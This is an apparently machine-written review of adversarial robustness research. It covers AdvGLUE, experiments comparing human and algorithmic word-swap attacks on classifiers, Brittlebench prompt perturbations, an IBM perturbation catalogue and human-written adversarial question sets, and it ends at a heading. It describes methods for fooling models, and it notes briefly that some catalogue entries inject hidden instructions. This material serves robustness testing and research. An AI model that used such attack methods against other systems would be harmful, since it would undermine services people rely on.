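The leaderboard on the AdvGLUE website ends in July 2022 with a top score of 65.45%, well below what GPT-4 scored a year later without training on the tasks. The site's maintainers released the hidden test set, with its labels, in January 2024. Models trained since then may have seen the answers, so a high score is now harder to interpret.

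Researchers still use both benchmarks. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) included 576 AdvGLUE prompts and 38,054 AdvGLUE++ prompts in *aiXamine*, a safety evaluation of more than 50 models. They describe GPT-4o as susceptible to adversarial attacks and single out MNLI prompts as a weakness of OpenAI's models. Their overview calls the AdvGLUE items jailbreak prompts, which is misleading because the items are ordinary classification questions with altered wording. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) used AdvGLUE++ to test whether compressing a language model makes it less robust.

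AdvGLUE++ has 66 times as many prompts as AdvGLUE. If an evaluation combines the two sets and counts every prompt equally, a model's score depends mainly on AdvGLUE++, whose labels are less certain.

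## An experiment that gave people and algorithms the same word-swapping task

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 43 crowd workers and four algorithms swapped words in the same 170 film reviews to fool the same sentiment classifier. TextFooler, one of the algorithms, produced valid examples more than three times as often as the workers did. AdvGLUE's scores can't be used to judge whether people or algorithms make better attacks, because its human-written items cover a different mix of tasks from its word swaps and follow different rules.

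### How the experiment worked

The target was a RoBERTa model that correctly classified 93.8% of ordinary reviews from the IMDb test set. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could replace single words in a review but not add or delete any. After each change, they saw the model's new answer and its confidence. The page also highlighted the words that most affected the model. Workers had to submit at least 15 versions of each review, and each earned $12.40.

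Crowd workers did three practice tasks before the main one. They wrote a film review, wrote another to fool the model, and then swapped words in an existing review without having to preserve its meaning. They fooled the model 80% of the time with their own reviews and 86% of the time with unrestricted swaps. Their success rate fell to 49% in the main task, which required them to preserve meaning and grammar. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowd workers in the main task.

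The algorithms were TextFooler, BAE, SememePSO and a faster version of the genetic attack, all run with TextAttack's default settings. Independent raters then scored the sentiment of every text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with three or four ratings per text. An average below 3 counted as negative and one above 3 as positive. Other raters scored how natural each text sounded.

### What people and algorithms achieved

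The share of all reviews that an attacker turns into valid adversarial examples is

valid yield = attack success rate × share of successes that keep their sentiment

For people, this is 48.8% × 58%, or about 28%.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that keep their sentiment | Valid yield | Texts with added grammar errors | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 34.7% | 10.9 |
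| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 92.4% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 22.4% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 56.5% | 515 |

*Query counts cover only successful examples that kept their sentiment.*

TextFooler and SememePSO were far ahead. The gaps between people, the genetic attack and BAE are small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 170 reviews. All the yields are approximate because the researchers left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3. Counting those texts as having lost their sentiment would lower the yields.

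The workers' 48.8% success rate overstates the classifier's errors, because many of the successful attempts changed the review's sentiment, and the classifier correctly changed its answer. Only 58% of successful attempts kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of unsuccessful ones. These figures imply that the classifier changed its answer about 80% of the time when the workers had changed the sentiment, and 38% of the time when they hadn't.

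Among valid successes, the average naturalness rating fell by 0.50 points for people's texts and 0.67 for TextFooler's. It fell by about 0.2 for BAE and SememePSO and rose slightly for the genetic attack. None of the differences between people and algorithms was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

### One review, five attacks

One of the reviews recommends a film to anyone who has trouble sleeping and calls it "one of the dullest movies" the writer has ever seen.

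| Version | Words changed | Model's answer | Naturalness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | negative | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Worker | trouble → difficulty, sleeping → resting, nap → break, neat → clever, sweet → delightful, boggles → amazes, dullest → simplest | positive | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| TextFooler | dullest → neatest | positive | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| SememePSO | dullest → deepest | positive | 4.3 | 1.0 |
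| BAE | dullest → liest | positive | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Genetic attack | 14 words, including pop → dad, neat → groovy and ever → always | negative | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Three of the algorithms needed only one swap, while the worker made seven. BAE's replacement, "liest", is not a word, and errors like this probably contribute to its poor grammar results. The genetic attack changed "pop in this movie" to "dad in this movie" but failed.

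### Why TextFooler's 93% is plausible

In TextFooler's version of the review, the writer calls the film one of the "neatest" they have seen, which reverses the original claim. Raters still gave the altered review the lowest possible sentiment score, because the rest of it describes the film as a cure for insomnia.

This explains most of the apparent conflict with Hauser and colleagues, whose raters rejected most of TextFooler's swaps for changing the meaning. In the 2023 survey *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, which asked about sentiment, individual readers gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the recorded label. If each reader is right with probability *p* = 0.859 and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

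*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) ≈ 95%

That is close to the 93% that Mozes and colleagues found by averaging several ratings. The 2023 survey also found that changing more words made a text's meaning less clear but had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the recorded label. TextFooler's yield would probably be much lower in NLI, where a single word often decides the answer.

### Why people did worse than TextFooler

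The rules prevented people from doing most of what they do well. Someone writing freely could fool a sentiment classifier with "The best moment was the end credits", but swapping single words cannot add that joke to an existing review, or create a question like the one in *Beat the AI* about whether Warsaw is closer to Berlin or the Baltic Sea. People could only search for near-synonyms that happened to confuse the model, and a program can try far more of them. Mozes and colleagues suggest that word-level rules may be unrealistic even for people, and that attacks on whole phrases may work better.

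People also chose different words from TextFooler. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed the examples from the experiment that had kept their sentiment and found that, on average, a worker's replacement was about 1.8 times rarer in the classifier's training data than the original word, while TextFooler's was about 12 times rarer. A model has seen few examples of a rare word, so it may be more likely to misjudge it. The workers' replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than TextFooler's.

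The experiment covered one task and one target model, and its 43 workers were hired for a short job. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin note that the data do not include the workers' language skills. More skilled or better-paid writers might do better, although the researchers who tried the task did no better than the workers.

### Were people more efficient?

Mozes and colleagues conclude that people were much more efficient, because their valid examples took an average of only 10.9 queries. That figure leaves out the queries spent on failures. If *s* is the success rate, *Q*ₛ and *Q*ᵤ the average queries for successful and unsuccessful attacks, and *y* the valid yield, then

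queries per valid example ≈ (*s* *Q*ₛ + (1 − *s*) *Q*ᵤ) / *y*

For people, this is (0.488 × 10.9 + 0.512 × 17.5) / 0.283, or about 50, which is still far fewer than TextFooler and BAE need. TextFooler needs about 570, and BAE needs about 1,060 because it fails more than half the time.

But the count also leaves out the queries used to highlight important words. The program finds these words by replacing each word in turn with an unknown one and running the model again. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that IMDb reviews average 280 words. Adding 280 queries per review raises the human figure from 50 to about 1,040, nearly twice TextFooler's.

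It isn't clear how much the workers needed this help. The order in which they changed words was almost unrelated to the highlighting, although attacks that changed more important words succeeded somewhat more often.

Workers also took an average of 111 minutes to attack their four reviews, though times varied widely. At a valid yield of 28%, that is over an hour and a half of work per valid example. For a researcher who can run the model cheaply, this time matters far more than a few hundred queries. Queries matter more to someone attacking a paid online service, and *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a word-swapping attack designed to work with few queries.

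### People working with a program

*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) describes a word-swapping tool in which a program searches and a person judges the results. The tool has two modes. In one, the program highlights up to five important words and lists possible replacements for each, and the person chooses from the lists or types another word. In the other, the person edits freely and the program updates the highlighting after each change.

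One film description contains the phrase "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". An automatic attack fooled the classifier by changing "Blue" to "disconsolate", but the resulting phrase made no sense. A person also fooled it by changing "Blue Ribbon" to "cheap", and that version read normally.

In a pilot with 532 examples, people using the tool succeeded about as often as the automatic attacks, and their texts scored higher for grammar and plausibility. People working without the tool succeeded less often. However, You and Lowd made and rated all the examples themselves, and their full user study had not begun. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) cites their work as a reason for giving question writers live feedback from models.

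Stronger evidence comes from question answering, where people can write freely. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues gave crowd workers a program that suggested questions, which the workers could accept, edit or ignore. The best versions of the program suggested questions that the target model had already got wrong. The target was an ELECTRA model with extra training to resist such questions.

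| Help for the writer | Verified model error rate | Median time per verified error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Suggested questions | 6.30% | 21 minutes |
| Suggested questions and answers | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

*Both kinds of suggestion came from programs trained on AdversarialQA.*

The tool made collecting verified errors about seven times faster, but the resulting questions were better training data only for some tests. A model trained with questions that people wrote with the help of suggested questions and answers scored 30.3 F1 on the hardest *Beat the AI* test, compared with 26.9 for one trained with unaided adversarial questions. On a group of outside datasets, it scored lower, at 55.2 compared with 58.8.

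### Language models as attackers

A language model can suggest better synonyms than TextFooler's word vectors do. In LLM-Attack, Wang and colleagues' method, a chatbot lists replacements that fit the sentence, and a program then tries them much as TextFooler would. Under the same constraints, LLM-Attack fooled a BERT model on 53.7% of IMDb reviews, while TextFooler fooled it on 76.0%. Human judges agreed with the recorded label for 89.1% of LLM-Attack's examples, compared with 78.3% of TextFooler's and 90.2% of unaltered texts. If those rates hold for IMDb, TextFooler still fools the model without changing the label people would give on more reviews, about 60% against 48%. There were only two judges, so the difference in validity is uncertain.

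*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which people and Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, rewrote whole texts. Both received the same instructions and had up to ten tries to reverse a classifier's judgment of whether a personal story was true or invented, without changing the story's meaning.

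| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Overall, people and Llama succeeded about equally often (52% and 54% of the time). As in the film review experiment, people's rewrites were less faithful to the original than Llama's. Raters compared each rewrite with a short summary of the story, and the researchers removed the 70 worst-rated human rewrites, nearly a quarter of all the human rewrites, but none of Llama's. They had already removed 52 of Llama's 330 attempts for shortening the text too much. If all the removed rewrites count as failures, the success rates fall to about 40% for people and 45% for Llama.

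Much of Llama's success with invented stories came from its ordinary writing style. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase the stories, the classifier judged 35.4% of the invented ones to be true. When they asked it to fool the classifier, its first attempts succeeded 53.8% of the time. Neither instruction worked on the first attempt with true stories, probably because Llama's rewriting made almost any story look more truthful to this classifier.

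## Brittlebench: automatic perturbations for current large language models

Most of the early attacks targeted models fine-tuned for a single task, such as sorting film reviews. A current large language model can do many tasks, and the prompt determines which one. The prompt for a multiple-choice question contains an instruction, the question, the answer options and sometimes a few worked examples. Changing any of these can change the model's answer, and earlier research found that even reordering the options can lower a model's score.

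TextFooler needs the model's score for each label to find out which words matter, but many commercial models now return only text. An attacker can see whether an edit changed the answer, but not whether it came close. Fixed rules that need no feedback, like TextFlint's, are therefore a practical way to test these models.

In 2023, Kaijie Zhu and colleagues introduced PromptRobust, an early benchmark of how well large language models handle adversarial changes to their prompts. It altered prompts at the level of characters, words, sentences and meaning, according to *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026).

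### Fifteen ways to alter a prompt

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 perturbations to existing tests. They grouped the perturbations into four families:

| Family | Perturbations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, deleted stop words, extra spaces (two kinds), merged words, split words | What is the captial of France? |
| Prompt padding | quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at both ends | """What is the capital of France?""" |
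| Prompt augmentation | a persona, an emotional phrase, an added explanatory paraphrase | I'm really eager to know this. What is the capital of France? |
| Paraphrasing | new vocabulary, new sentence structure, free rewording | Which city is France's capital? |

*The examples are illustrative.*

Brittlebench uses six multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers many academic subjects, ARC covers school science, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MathQA contains mathematical word problems, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning. The models tested were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen3 families.

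Claude and GPT-5 had to reply with only the letter of an answer, and GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning. In the paper's October 2026 revision, the open-weight models could reason in writing before answering. This difference probably helps explain why Qwen3-32B outscored Claude on the unaltered questions, and it makes the two groups hard to compare.

### How much accuracy the models lost

The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on average across the six tests, under one perturbation from each family. None of the prompts included worked examples.

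| Model | Unaltered score | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 14.8 | −1.8 |

*A negative number is a gain.*

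Typos lowered every model's performance. Quotation marks around the prompt hardly affected the two commercial models but greatly lowered the performance of some open-weight ones. Combining perturbations usually lowered performance further, and some pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by about 45%.

The largest reported loss rose from about 12% in the first version of the paper, from March 2026, to about 21% in the revision. A change in scoring probably explains much of the difference. At first, the researchers compared the probabilities that an open-weight model assigned to the options, so the model always had an answer. In the revision, the model had to write its choice inside a tag for a program to extract. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 10.7%, although guessing would score over 20%. The model probably often failed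 to answer in the required form. That would be a problem for software that depends on the model, but it doesn't show that quotation marks made the questions harder to understand.

Code-writing tests have a similar problem. Word-level changes cut Qwen-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 37.2% to 0.9%. The intended logic was often still correct, but the models had copied stray spaces from the prompt into their programs, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so the programs wouldn't run.

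Twelve of the 15 perturbations lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, including extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's by only 0.2. The other three, all forms of padding, lowered GPT-5's score by less than one point each. Even the mildest edits to a question lowered it by about four points, so some of the loss may come from another difference between those runs and the baseline. The loss also varied widely between tests. For the worst type of paraphrase, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

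### Wording or difficulty?

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. To measure this, Romanou and colleagues separate two reasons why a model gets some answers right and others wrong: some questions are harder than others, and some wordings of the same question produce different answers. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of the prompt. Then

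Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

The first term is the variance between questions, after averaging each question's results over all its versions. The second is the average variance between versions of the same question. Suppose a model answers three questions, each in four versions:

| Question | Correct answers | Average | Variance between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
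| B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The three averages have a variance of 0.17, which is due to difficulty. The average variance between versions is 0.25/3, or 0.08, which is due to wording. Wording therefore accounts for a third of the total variance of 0.25.

Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs also counts as an effect of wording. The shares also depend on which perturbations they chose, and a harsher set would raise them.

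Wording can account for a large share of the variance without causing a large loss of accuracy. Suppose a model answers 20 questions in 20 versions each and makes one mistake on every question, each time in a different version. Wording then accounts for all of the variance, but the model's accuracy is 95% in every version.

Guessing can also make wording account for a large share of the variance, because a model that guesses will get a question right in some versions and wrong in others. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these tests, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them. That is plausible for MMLU, but guessing is a more likely explanation for GPQA, where nine open-weight models in another 2026 study averaged only 45%.

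### How often the ranking changed

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *perturber* describes this as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases, which would be a much stronger result, because six models form 15 pairs and a swap in any one of them changes the ranking. In the March version, three of the six models also had average scores within two points of one another before any perturbation.

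Rank correlation measures how much the order changed. It is 1 if two rankings are identical. For six models, if *d* is the number of places that each model moves, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 35

Swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking gives a rank correlation of 1 − 2/35, or 0.94. Splitting words gave an average of 0.88 when the prompt had no worked examples, about the same as two such swaps. Adding blank lines gave 0.63, slightly lower than the correlation would be if the best model dropped to fourth place. Most perturbations therefore changed the ranking only slightly, but padding could change which model looked best.

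### Did the questions keep their answers?

Romanou and colleagues define a perturbation as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. Their program does not put typos in equations. They also measured an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between the vectors of the original and altered questions, but such scores can miss small changes that matter.

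A better check covered the four riskiest perturbations: typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words. Three experts judged 35 questions for each combination of test and perturbation, or 840 in all. GPT-5, with medium reasoning, judged 2,400 questions and found five whose answer was no longer reliable. In the few failures, the perturbation had damaged a critical phrase, for example by splitting "greater than".

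The resulting preservation rate of 99.8% is probably too high. GPT-5's judgments matched the experts' 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 rejected almost no questions, most of the mismatches must be questions that the experts thought had changed, so the true failure rate could be nearer 6%. This is only a rough estimate, because the experts disagreed among themselves on about 11% of judgments. If 6% of the questions were invalid, they could account for most of the 4.3 points that Claude lost to typos, but not for all of the 9.3 points that GPT-5 lost.

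GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and three experts rated a sample of them on a five-point scale. About 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5.

### Why typos do more harm than paraphrases

Without worked examples in the prompt, paraphrasing did little harm to the scores of any model except GPT-5, and it raised the scores of two Llama models. Romanou and colleagues give two possible reasons. The models may cope better with rewording than with typos, or GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier, by standardising their language or by being the kind of text that language models handle best. If the second reason is right, human paraphrases might lower scores more than GPT-4o's did, but they did not test this.

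*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of typos. A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A typo such as "expkains" breaks a familiar word into rare pieces, which attract too much of the model's attention. Fluent paraphrases and fillers such as "um" leave words whole, and adding fillers barely affected the models' accuracy.

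The experiment to isolate this effect gave mixed results. On 500 school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% on the originals, 66.2% with extra neutral words and 64.2% with keyboard typos that made the prompt equally long. But the model still scored 68.2% when neighbouring letters were swapped, which broke up words just as much as the typos did. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, the same rate of letter swaps lowered the same model's score on the same maths test by 28 points, so the result evidently depends on details of the set-up. An analysis of 4,160 examples supports their explanation better, because broken-up words were the best single predictor of a correct answer turning wrong.

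Broken words cannot explain the damage from quotation marks, which leave the question itself intact.

Letting a model reason before it answers helps only a little. Three of the most harmful word-level perturbations lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.38 points when it reasoned step by step and by 2.79 points when it did not. A language model that graded the reasoning also scored it slightly lower on the altered questions.

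### Are capable models robust to rewording?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness mostly depends on how well a model has mastered a task. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film-review sentiment to GPQA. Each item appeared in 24 versions, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of noise and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The noise consisted of replacing spaces with another character, such as a tab, or adding random strings to both ends of the prompt. A model counted as robust on an item only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

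Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On film reviews, the models scored 95–97% and gave consistent answers on 81–94% of items. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes independently in each of the 24 versions, it would get 0.97²⁴, or 48%, of the items right every time. Exceeding 48% is weak evidence of robustness, because models tend to repeat their mistakes on the same difficult items.

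This link is partly arithmetic, because a very high score on every version guarantees some consistency. A model that scores 99.5% on each of 24 versions can make mistakes on at most 12% of the items across all versions (24 × 0.5%), so it must be consistent on at least 88%.

Accuracy doesn't explain every difference in consistency. The open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had almost the same accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. A model can also be very stable while nearly always failing. In an older benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite as support, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4% on one financial dataset but was the most robust of the 14 models.

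These findings conflict with Brittlebench less than they seem to. Romanou and colleagues conclude that robustness is separate from average performance and cannot be inferred from it. But the models they studied had not mastered the six tests, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would also expect unstable answers. The 92.4% also comes largely from comparing easy tasks with hard ones, while Brittlebench compares models on the same tasks.

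Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that robustness may deserve less attention because it will improve as models do, but Brittlebench gives a good reason to keep measuring it. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored within about three points of each other on the unaltered questions, but quotation marks lowered the smaller model's score by 16.5 points and the larger one's by 4.6. Their accuracy on the unaltered questions would not have predicted this difference. The case for less testing also rests on experiments that included no typos or commercial models.

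Results from older models also cast doubt on whether scale improves robustness. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the larger of two Llama-2 chat models had the higher average score, but its scores varied slightly more between prompts. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

Newer models still have trouble with typos. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on four fairly easy sets of questions, with typos in 10% of the words:

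| Model | Unaltered | Keyboard typos | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4 scored about 90% on clean text, higher than GPT-4o, but its score dropped more when keyboard typos were added. The drop was larger with high reasoning, though with only 100 questions from each set, the gap between the two reasoning settings could partly be due to chance.

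Golsefid (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, which used 4,473 altered versions of 100 school maths problems. The stronger of the four models tested, such as o4-mini, coped well with paraphrases, typos and changes of layout. All four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. However, a model "collapses" in this study only when its accuracy falls below 80% of its original level. A model that starts at 91% could lose 18 points without collapsing, so GPT-5.4's losses to typos would not count as a collapse.

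In *AgentPerturb*, Xu and colleagues tested ten still newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. They removed information from the agents' instructions or other inputs, or added irrelevant or false information. On one set of 25 professional tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4% of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 47%, although the two differed by only one point on a general index of ability. These edits change the information an agent receives, so the results don't show how the same models would handle a reworded question.

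The results suggest that strong models can usually handle a clean paraphrase of a task they do well, though GPT-5's unexplained losses may be an exception. Typos are a separate weakness that persists even in higher-scoring models.

### perturber: one definition for each change

Such studies are hard to compare because each team writes its own code for changes with the same name. "Typos" may mean hitting a neighbouring key in one study and swapping two letters in another, and those two changes affected GPT-5.4 differently. *perturber* describes an IBM service from October 2026 that addresses this with a shared catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families.

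A user sends the service a text, the name of one perturbation, its settings and a number called a seed, which fixes any random choices. For most perturbations, the same request always returns the same text. Users can combine perturbations by sending the result back in a second request. The service doesn't run or score the model under test, so researchers can use it with any evaluation software. It offers ten of Brittlebench's perturbations in both the original code and its own versions.

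Of the 68 entries, one returns the text unchanged, for comparison, and eight add hidden instructions or otherwise change the task. The remaining 59 are for testing robustness. Some replace letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, wrap lines as an email program might, or reorder the fields in a template for structured output. Those that use a language model, such as the paraphrases, can give a different result each time, so researchers who need identical test items have to share the transformed texts.

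In one test, changing "Which is a renewable resource?" to "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?" switched a model's answer from trees to aluminum. Another perturbation, which swaps easily confused words such as "of" and "off", lowered average accuracy on 1,172 science questions by less than one point but changed about fifty answers on each model. Reporting only average accuracy would hide most of these changes, because some wrong answers became right.

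A perturbation can follow a shared definition and still be invalid. When a Llama model judged whether altered texts kept their meaning, it accepted all the layout changes but only 74% of the word-level ones. Brittlebench's 99.8% is far higher, partly because its judge had the easier task of deciding whether the correct answer was still the same. The service's check also used only six source texts, so researchers who apply its perturbations to a new test still need to check the results.

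## AdvQA and Humanity's Last Exam: human-written questions screened against recent models

As models improved, ordinary crowd workers found it hard to fool them, and later projects recruited people with unusual skills instead. Five expert quiz writers wrote the trivia questions in AdvQA, which informed people can answer but models often can't. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions at the limits of their fields, which most people can't answer either.

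### Quiz writers against models

According to *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, crowd workers in an early trial often wrote ambiguous questions, such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?" The researchers therefore turned to the trivia community, whose members already write difficult questions that have to be fair to human players.

Each writer began with the Wikipedia page for the intended answer. As the writer typed a question, the screen showed which passages two search programs retrieved, what several models answered and which words most affected the answer. If the right answer came up first, the writer could rephrase the clue that gave it away.

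The models used to screen AdvQA's questions were small, even for spring 2023. They included DistilBERT and T5, which were much weaker than GPT-4, released the same year. The researchers tested GPT-4 only after the screening, so its mistakes on AdvQA are fairer evidence of weakness than mistakes by a model the questions were written to fool would be.

The five writers produced 399 questions. An editor corrected and filtered them, and eight teams of three or four trivia experts then answered them in tournaments and flagged any that seemed unfair. This left 182 questions. One asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter in BRICS. A person correctly answered "Putin", while GPT-4 named the country, "Russia", instead of its president. Another asks which play you get by subtracting four from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. These are two of the Seven Sisters colleges,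 so the answer is *Three Sisters*.

### How AdvScore compares people with models

AdvScore measures how much better skilled people do on a question than skilled models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of everyone who took a test and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If β is the answerer's skill, θ the question's difficulty and γ how sharply the chance of success rises with skill, the chance of a correct answer is

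*p*(β) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

The researchers take the people with above-average skill and average their skill to get β_H, then do the same for models to get β_M. The margin between them on a question is

μ = *p*(β_H) − *p*(β_M)

and the question's score is

AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

Here κ is a bonus for questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. The paper defines it by the area under a curve, but for this model it simplifies to κ = 1 − e^(−γ). The penalty δ, meant to mark down ambiguous questions, is the average spread in the most skilled people's estimated chances of success.

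In a hypothetical example, a question has difficulty 0.5 and γ = 2, β_H is 1 and β_M is 0.5. People then have a 73% chance of success and models have a 50% chance, so μ = 0.23. With κ = 0.86 and δ = 0.1, the score is 0.23 × 1.86 / 1.1, or about 0.39. If the question were so vague that skill hardly mattered (γ = 0.2), the chances would be 52% and 50%, and the score would be about 0.03.

A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions. The researchers compared AdvQA with three older sets, using answers from people and ten models:

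| Dataset | Contents | μ | κ | δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | trivia by expert writers | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | quiz questions written against models | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | claims to check, written as a game | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | two-step general knowledge | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

Putting AdvQA's averages into the formula gives 0.17 × 1.93 / 1.08 = 0.30, close to the reported 0.31. A negative score means skilled models did better than skilled people.

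AdvScore is more useful for whole datasets than for single questions. Since γ is always positive, the sign of μ depends only on whether β_H is greater than β_M, and both are the same for every question. Every question in a dataset should therefore get a score with the same sign. This explains why Bamboogle's question about the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered has an AdvScore of −0.365, even though people got it right 45% of the time and models only 17%. The paper presents such cases as evidence that AdvScore is more informative than raw accuracy, but the formula would produce them even if the question were easier for people.

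The penalty for ambiguity also has little effect, lowering no dataset's score in the table by more than about a tenth. Experts' estimated chances can differ widely only on questions where skill matters, so δ tends to be lowest for the vague questions it is meant to penalize.

### How the older sets lost their effect

The researchers recalculated each dataset's score for 2020 to 2024, adding new models each year, to see how quickly adversarial questions go out of date. TrickMe had the highest score with the models of 2020 but then fell sharply, while AdvQA's score fell the least. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. A typical Bamboogle question asks who directed the highest-grossing film, which takes two simple steps. GPT-4 named James Cameron, while a person did not know the answer.

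The decline within each set is more convincing than the ranking between sets. Trivia teams and 165 crowd workers answered AdvQA's questions, but only crowd workers answered Bamboogle's, so AdvQA's lead may partly reflect better human players. The paper also reports that common sense was the tactic that contributed most to AdvQA's scores, but only eight of the 182 questions relied on it.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

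Humanity's Last Exam had a different purpose. Models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, so the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI wanted a test that left more room for improvement. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the questions were collected. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

Scale Labs reports that the contributors to Humanity's Last Exam were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, from over 500 institutions in 50 countries. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

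A contributor submitted a question, its answer and an explanation. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, then tried to answer the question. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed.

| Stage | Questions |
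|---|---|
| Attempts to submit a question | over 70,000 |
| Passed the models and went to human reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Final public set | 2,500 |

In the first round of review, people with graduate training in the field scored each question and suggested improvements. Organisers and expert reviewers then chose which to accept, and kept some back as a private set to detect models that had memorised the public one. Phan and colleagues announced the first public release, with 3,000 questions, in January 2025. Later checks for errors and for answers that were easy to find online reduced it to 2,500.

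The reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. A full check of such specialised questions could take hours, so the recorded answer often depended on one contributor's word.

### Why the screen lets wrong answers through

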